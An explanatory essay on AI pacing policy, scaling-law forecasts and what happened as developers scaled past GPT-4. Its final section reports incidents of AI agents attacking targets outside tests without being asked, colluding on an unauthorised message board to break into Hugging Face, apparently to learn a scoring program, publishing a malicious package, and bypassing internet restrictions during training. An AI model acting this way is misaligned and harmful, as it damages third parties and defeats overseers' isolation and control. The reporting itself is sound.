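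SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much milder. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under both the California and New York laws, a developer can build whatever it likes if it publishes its safety plans and reports its incidents. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the cost of a hundredfold run.

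All five use compute to identify the models or developers that have to meet other duties, and none of them limits compute itself. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends this use. The paper describes a threshold as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny and be kept up to date.

The choice of figure still affects which developers have to comply. At 10^26, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B fall below the line and Grok 4 is above it. GPT-4.5 could be on either side, because outside estimates of its training compute vary widely. Anthropic's June 2026 framework goes back to 10^25, but The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover only developers that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air complains that Anthropic's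 draft legislation uses the same 10^25 line, which Hot Air puts at 1% of the compute used to train today's frontier models. No developer has confirmed using the 10^27 this implies, and a revenue or spending test would exempt small companies in any case.

### Rules that reach the training run

A law could also decide which models get trained. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that he would set up an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. If a company needed such a licence before each large training run, the government would decide, run by run, whether scaling continued.

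*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban "superintelligence", with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence by ability, including any system that matches or exceeds human cognition across a broad range of tasks, and the sponsors' summary gives no compute figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

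Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 before its release, supported a less drastic measure, the responsible scaling policy, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Under such a policy, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities would make it stop and which protections would let it continue. Christiano did not think these policies could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt one and nobody would properly oversee those that did. But he expected them to make regulation easier, since lawmakers could copy what had worked.

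Christiano thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting measures that would often cause temporary pauses. Governments might require new protections before a company trained a model larger than any in existence. Some protections, such as much better security, could take a long time, and the company would have to wait. Or governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models could grow, to make progress smoother and less surprising for society.

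He gave no number for the growth limit, but suppose the law let effective compute triple each year. A developer starting from GPT-4 would need a little over four years to reach a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute. If better methods alone doubled what each operation achieved every year, physical compute could grow only 1.5-fold a year, because 2 × 1.5 = 3. Reaching a hundred times GPT-4's physical compute would then take more than eleven years. Unlike anything in the table, this would be a real cap on scale. But to enforce it, regulators would have to measure effective compute, which even developers struggle to do.

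Amodei moved toward control of training during 2026. In June he wanted independent testers to examine models above a compute threshold, and he wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model's deployment. He left training alone. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI objected that this missed the point. Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, argued that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, because restricting deployment does not address catastrophic risks. By November Amodei's proposed law covered development as well. It has five principles, which Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, summarises in detail:

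1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
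3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with much the same access as an employee, as bank supervisors do in banks.
4. Companies would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

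The law would apply only to frontier companies. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm. UA.News reports that Amodei considered limiting the compute companies devote to new capabilities, but preferred to block models based on their capabilities.

That preference makes it harder to stop a run before it starts, because an untrained model has no abilities to test. An agency could halt a run partway through if early tests showed that the model had crossed a threshold, or forbid a successor because the current model was already too dangerous. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a forecast to refuse a run before it starts. The waiting period would slow the arrival of better models without forbidding any run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer one, perhaps nine months.

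It is unclear how hard Anthropic will push for any of this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was quite different. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. One of the lobbyists later promised to revise it.

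### Whether a pause needs a law

Despite these differences, one could argue that the separation is artificial, because if only a law can make a pause last, anyone who wants a lasting pause is asking for regulation. Amodei gives this view some support, since he thinks only a law will make every company comply. Christiano does too. He estimated that very good scaling policies might cut the risk from AI tenfold, but when a reader challenged the figure, he explained that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI development.

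Companies could also try to agree on limits among themselves. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry standards of this kind hours after Amodei's November essay, without stating a role for the government. But Amodei had warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). A long industry-wide pause probably needs a law, or at least a government's permission.

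Whether a pause would be good is a separate question from whether anyone could enforce one, and when people treat them as one question, it is hard to tell what they believe. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Amodei in his newsletter, thezvi. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. That is a reason not to pause alone, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with people like Yudkowsky is partly about politics. If he wouldn't, he has to rely on his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

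The prospect of a law changes what a company should do. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An executive who would willingly stop for two years along with everyone else might reasonably refuse to stop alone. Legislators need some view about scaling before they can write the law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon, and worries that they will adopt a flawed method because nobody has worked out a good one. Amodei's essay does not provide one either, since it leaves an agency to set the capability thresholds.

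That agency would face the decision that executives face now. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that it could make the decision well, because nobody knows how to judge reliably what dangers a model might pose in the future. Common Dreams reports their fear that companies would continue to act as dangerously as before, but with government approval.

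## How well a larger model's abilities can be predicted

A company deciding on a training run, or an agency approving one, has to rely on forecasts. Developers can forecast a planned model's pretraining loss quite accurately, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do, which matters more to the decision.

### Forecasting the loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The logarithm step gives 1.39 for a token the model gave a 25% chance and 0.11 for one it gave a 90% chance. The average is the loss, also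 called log-perplexity. A loss of 1 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, because e^−1 ≈ 0.37.

In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

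L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. No model's loss can fall below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little training text.

Suppose a developer has a hundred times more compute and splits it evenly, so that N and D each grow tenfold. The parameter term then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the text term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's N and D, but a model with 420 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens would take the same estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP:

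| | GPT-4's compute | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 420 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| Training tokens | 8.4 trillion | 84 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Text term | 0.099 | 0.052 |
| Loss | 1.83 | 1.76 |

The larger run cuts the reducible loss in half but the total loss by only 4%. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 16% to 17%. No one could tell from these numbers alone whether the new model would be a slightly better chatbot or a competent scientist.

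The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI read DeepMind's data points off a chart and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They got a floor of 1.82, which is higher than the loss of 1.76 that the original values predict for the hundredfold model. With their values, the loss would fall from 1.90 to 1.85. The fall is small under both fits, but they give different estimates of how much further the loss could drop.

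Later work has made the forecasts more useful. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how loss falls throughout a training run, not just its final value. After rescaling, the loss curves of small and large models matched, provided that settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) were right for the amount of data. A developer can therefore compare a large run in progress with small finished ones, and a run that departs from the shared curve has probably gone wrong.

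But scaling laws describe a pattern that still has no agreed explanation. Mircea (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, points out that the laws give little insight into why larger models reach a lower loss. The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to expect it to hold over two more but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

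OpenAI tested both kinds of forecast on GPT-4 and described the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It predicted the loss from compute alone, using the formula L = aC^b + c, where c is the floor. It fitted the formula to small models trained in the same way that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

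OpenAI also forecast how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For each problem, it estimated how often a model's attempts succeed and took the logarithm. It then extrapolated the average of these logarithms rather than the share of problems solved. An improvement from 0.1% to 1% on a problem barely changes an ordinary score, but it changes the logarithm as much as an improvement from 10% to 100%.

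The forecasts worked well for most of the problems. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. However, OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems too rarely for anyone to measure a trend, and a newly acquired ability would show up on this kind of problem. The exercise shows that a developer can predict steady improvement at something small models can already do a little.

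Extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than GPT-3.5 on a task called "hindsight neglect". The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. The model is told how a bet turned out and has to judge whether the bet was sensible given the odds. Up to GPT-3.5, larger models did worse because they increasingly judged the bet by its outcome, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

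### The dispute over emergence

A good forecast of the loss can fail to predict abilities because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some rare skill, such as finding the flaw in a proof, and a larger model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from very poor to good at the skill, but the average loss falls by only ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045, which is less than a hundredth of the fall in the table above.

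Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described this combination in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In one of their examples, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%.

The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. One test is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers had suspected its basic design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and used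 about 2.5×10^24 FLOP of training compute, later scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in larger models' abilities came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time would then produce the full answer about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it would succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though per-token accuracy improves steadily.

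"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) found that when GPT-3 models received partial credit on arithmetic, their scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping suddenly. With more test questions, small models also did better than chance where earlier results had shown no ability. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also deliberately produced apparent emergent abilities in image models by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

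This is a strong explanation of the published jumps, and it gives developers a reason to look for partial success in small models. It is less reassuring about danger, because the harm from an attack on a computer network depends on whether the whole attack succeeds, even if the attacker's per-step success rate rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also drew their smooth curves after the fact, for tasks that people had already thought to test. To use the method in advance, a developer has to know which ability to look for.

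The choice of scoring method does not explain every sudden jump in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On some tests, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the team switched to smoother scores. This makes loss a better guide than size or compute, but the team identified the threshold from models that had already crossed it.

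Researchers have since tried to forecast the abilities of models that act on their own. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six methods. Two of them predict an agent's test score directly from either the model's release date or its training compute. The other four first use the date or the compute to predict a general measure of ability, and then predict the test score from that measure. The general measure is either an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, or the single number that best summarises a model's results on many tests. All six methods fit an S-shaped curve, which is hard until some models' scores have begun to rise.

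A forecast from release dates is also little help in deciding whether to train a particular larger model. The date stands in for everything that tends to improve over time, including compute, data and training methods, so the forecast holds only if the industry keeps improving these as it has before. A developer wants to compare the results of training the larger model with those of not training it.

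Even in 2024, it was a poor assumption that AI abilities would keep improving at the same rate. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. More reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, so Epoch AI could not cleanly separate their effects. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that kind of work. If so, a forecaster needs to know what the developer plans to train the model for, as well as how large the training run will be.

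### The loss figures of late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no loss figures for the leading closed models. That month OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted labs to base shared limits on such figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code, kept out of training. The figures are much lower than the 1.83 in the earlier table, partly because code is easier to predict than ordinary prose. The percentages below are e^−L.

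| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
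| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The mathematics case bears on the emergence dispute. OpenAI had regularly tested its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki, the important results began when it switched to the model at 0.76, and solutions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. People with a background in the field found it "deeply surreal". OpenAI was surprised even though it had tested for this ability repeatedly. An open problem is either solved or not, so a score for partial progress might have given some warning, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But if anyone at OpenAI kept such a score, it did not prevent the surprise.

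Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky making the same point in response to the chart. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and admits OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Models may reach that range soon. For METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model. Going from 0.76 to the range Pachocki describes would take five or six months at the newer rate and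 about three years at the older one.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His curve also falls over time. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's comparison of several models shows how much that leaves out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

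| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores below o1 and o3, which are reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were also nearly equal in loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Pachocki's essay lists the same weakness of loss as a measure of ability, since step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

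Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is under five times GPT-4's estimated total, and that many took far less. If that is right, outsiders who infer a Claude model's training compute from its test scores may be overestimating it, and a forecast based on FLOP alone would have missed much of what these models can do.

### Doubts about the acceleration

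OpenAI credits the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research, although it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered a simple version of this explanation. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, when the acceleration began, it finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put a very large training run at three or four months, so there was time for ordinary human research and one or two larger runs, using chips that had accumulated in the meantime.

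The earlier figures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was only slightly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI was catching up, the pace should slow once it has used its backlog of ideas and chips, but the pace could hold or rise if AI is increasingly doing the research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably discover many improvements to pretraining in a short time as soon as 2027, because the mathematics results arrived so suddenly. The steep line covers less than a year of models, which is too little to tell these explanations apart.

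The measurements may also mislead. Mowshowitz reports a worry about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token holds. If a new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will have a 5% higher loss. Starting from 0.91, that adds about 0.045, more than half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

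An uncorrected change of that kind would have hidden real progress after GPT-4, making the early line too flat and METR's factor of seven too large. But it could not have caused the bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around that time.

Changes in training data are a more serious problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by their loss on one fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. They found that at 10^19 FLOP, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs increased it 3.7-fold.

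OpenAI's training data surely changed between 2022 and 2026 as well. If code made up a larger share of the recent models' training data, their loss on OpenAI's codebase would fall even if they had improved little at anything else. Pachocki concedes a similar point, that code loss is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Losses are also hard to compare between laboratories, which use different data, tokenizers and test texts, so a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic may not indicate the same ability as a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI.

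OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Chance matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually easy file lowers the loss for all of them. Still, a small sample from one company is a narrow basis for measuring general intelligence. Newer models can also be trained on code that closely resembles the test code, which would lower their loss without making them more capable.

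Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, worries that the shape of the whole chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. The new mathematical results make it hard to believe that nothing real happened in 2026. They don't confirm the factor of seven, though, and even an accurate factor would not give the rate of progress in ability, because the floor is unknown. Pachocki expects successive drops in loss to get smaller as models approach the floor, while the gain in intelligence behind each drop gets larger.

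Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training FLOP. The current chart shows how OpenAI's loss fell over time, but not how much of the fall came from larger runs, so outsiders can't use it to estimate what ten times more compute would do.

### What a developer knows before a run

A developer has better information than outsiders because it can plot its own losses against compute. If it keeps the data and methods the same, it can probably forecast the final loss of a run a hundred times larger than its last one. OpenAI extrapolated over a factor of at least 10,000 in compute for GPT-4. But developers usually change the data and methods, so they need new small runs for each combination. Some improvements also shrink as models get larger, as the benefit of Meta's mathematics practice problems did.

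The developer can also forecast scores on tests that its smaller models sometimes pass. It has little evidence for a forecast when they always fail, and none when no test exists. It also can't tell from the loss how much reinforcement learning will add later. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came without any real change in loss.

A developer can get some of the missing information during the run by saving copies of the model and testing them. It might notice a new ability at a loss of 0.74, for example, and stop before reaching 0.70. But an unfinished model has usually had little or no reinforcement learning, so these tests can miss abilities that appear only after that stage. The developer can give a saved copy some of that later training and test it again. This takes extra compute and time, and the result still depends on which tasks the developer chooses.

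## What happened when developers scaled past GPT-4

Developers all kept scaling past GPT-4, so forecasts from 2023 and 2024 can now be checked. Most were about whether larger models would keep getting better. This matters to the case for stopping because a pause would have sacrificed very little progress if scaling was about to stop improving models anyway.

### Believers and sceptics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presented the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic expected developers to run short of good text within a year. He cited a rough extrapolation that an AI able to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP to train, about five billion times what GPT-4 used. At Chinchilla's ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 6×10^17 tokens, nearly 40,000 times what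 Meta used for Llama 3.1. Models would have to generate the missing data themselves, and the Skeptic saw no evidence that this worked. He thought reinforcement learning only brought out abilities a model already had.

The Believer answered that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model occasionally succeeds. If it solves a hard programming task once in 100 attempts, training can reward that success. The rate climbs to 10 in 100, then 90, and the developer moves on to harder tasks. Patel himself gave 70% odds that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and 30% odds that the Skeptic was right. By AGI, he meant roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work.

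In mid-2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI scaling myths*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that scaling alone had "virtually no chance" of producing AGI. They thought developers might be able to scale by another couple of orders of magnitude or might already have reached the limit. They compared language models to airliners, which stopped getting faster in the 1970s because fuel use mattered more to the market. They expected synthetic data to fill particular gaps, such as in mathematics or code, but not to replace human text in bulk. They thought self-play, in which a system learns from its own attempts as DeepMind's Go programs did, would work in few fields outside games, though programming might be one. They also expected companies to favour smaller models, since cost was holding customers back more than ability was.

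### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its engineers had aimed to use ten times more compute than GPT-4. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that no single cluster was big enough, so they had to spread the training over several. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o.

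GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. News outlets had already been announcing the end of scaling for some months.

tmychow checked whether the model had really fallen short. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so the differences between them came mostly from size and not from newer methods. When tmychow extended the line through their test scores, GPT-4.5 landed on it or slightly above. This assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the true multiple was nearer three, which is Epoch AI's low-precision estimate, the model beat the trend by more. Scaling had worked about as well as before, but developers had found a cheaper way to get a bigger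 improvement.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI wanted to apply the new reinforcement learning methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size but lacked the time, the chips for experiments and enough practice problems. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models kept outperforming its own at coding, so it pushed the methods as far as it could on a smaller model.

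*GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* reports that people in Washington took GPT-5 as proof that AI had stalled. It argues that the launch was botched but that the reasoning versions were clearly the best models available. Labenz's warning that "all bets are off" by GPT-5 was also wrong, since people commonly complained that the model was dull.

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions looked good by the end of 2025. They had predicted the move towards smaller models a year ahead and for the right reason, and had named programming as a field where a model might learn from its own attempts. But the plateau that many readers inferred from their essay lasted only months.

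### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost

In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated how much compute the new methods need, working from the few charts OpenAI had published. On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, letting the o1 model reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added about half as many points, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more compute.

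Ord then compared this with pretraining. Others had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more reasoning to match the benefit of 100 times more training. If reinforcement learning requires twice as many orders of magnitude of scaling as reasoning does, it would have to grow a millionfold to match a training increase as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Developers could afford the early gains from reinforcement learning because they had started from almost no spending on it. In Ord's illustration, it added 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to the cost of training o3. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5, because (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. The first reasoning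 models wrote about 30 times more text before answering.

Ord concluded from this that adding compute would improve AI more slowly than most people expected. That has not happened so far. According to OpenAI's own loss figures, its pretraining, which Ord considered stalled, began improving quickly again around February 2026. His cost estimates may still be right, although they are based on a few models and mostly one kind of test.

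The Skeptic's estimate of 10^35 FLOP turned out to be far too high. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for a year, would deliver about 2×10^28 FLOP, millions of times less than the Skeptic's figure. His doubt about reinforcement learning has held up better. Ord found that most of the early gain came from longer reasoning, and a smaller part from better answers at a fixed length.

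### What the models of 2026 can do

The clearest numbers come from mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had since corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but a correction of that size can't explain the jump. OpenAI has also published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors.

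The evidence on software is more mixed. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026 and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering. In November Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that then led the index, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

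Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Customers evidently find the newer models useful. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

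### Attacks that nobody ordered

Models that can find a flaw in a proof have also become good at finding flaws in computer systems. OpenAI grades its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose top two levels are High and Critical. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. The version OpenAI sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

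The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) without being asked, and against targets outside the exercise. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra's rate might be much lower with the safeguards on, but safeguards that block hacking requests may not prevent attacks that the user never requested.

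Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

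Anthropic had similar trouble when its model Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in the public library that Python programmers download from (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The package ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In October 2026, agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data.

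These incidents weaken the objection that training harms nobody and only release requires care. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and no customer was involved. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused some of its work as a result. If a model can act on a network while its developer is still training it, withholding the finished model can't prevent harm it causes during training.

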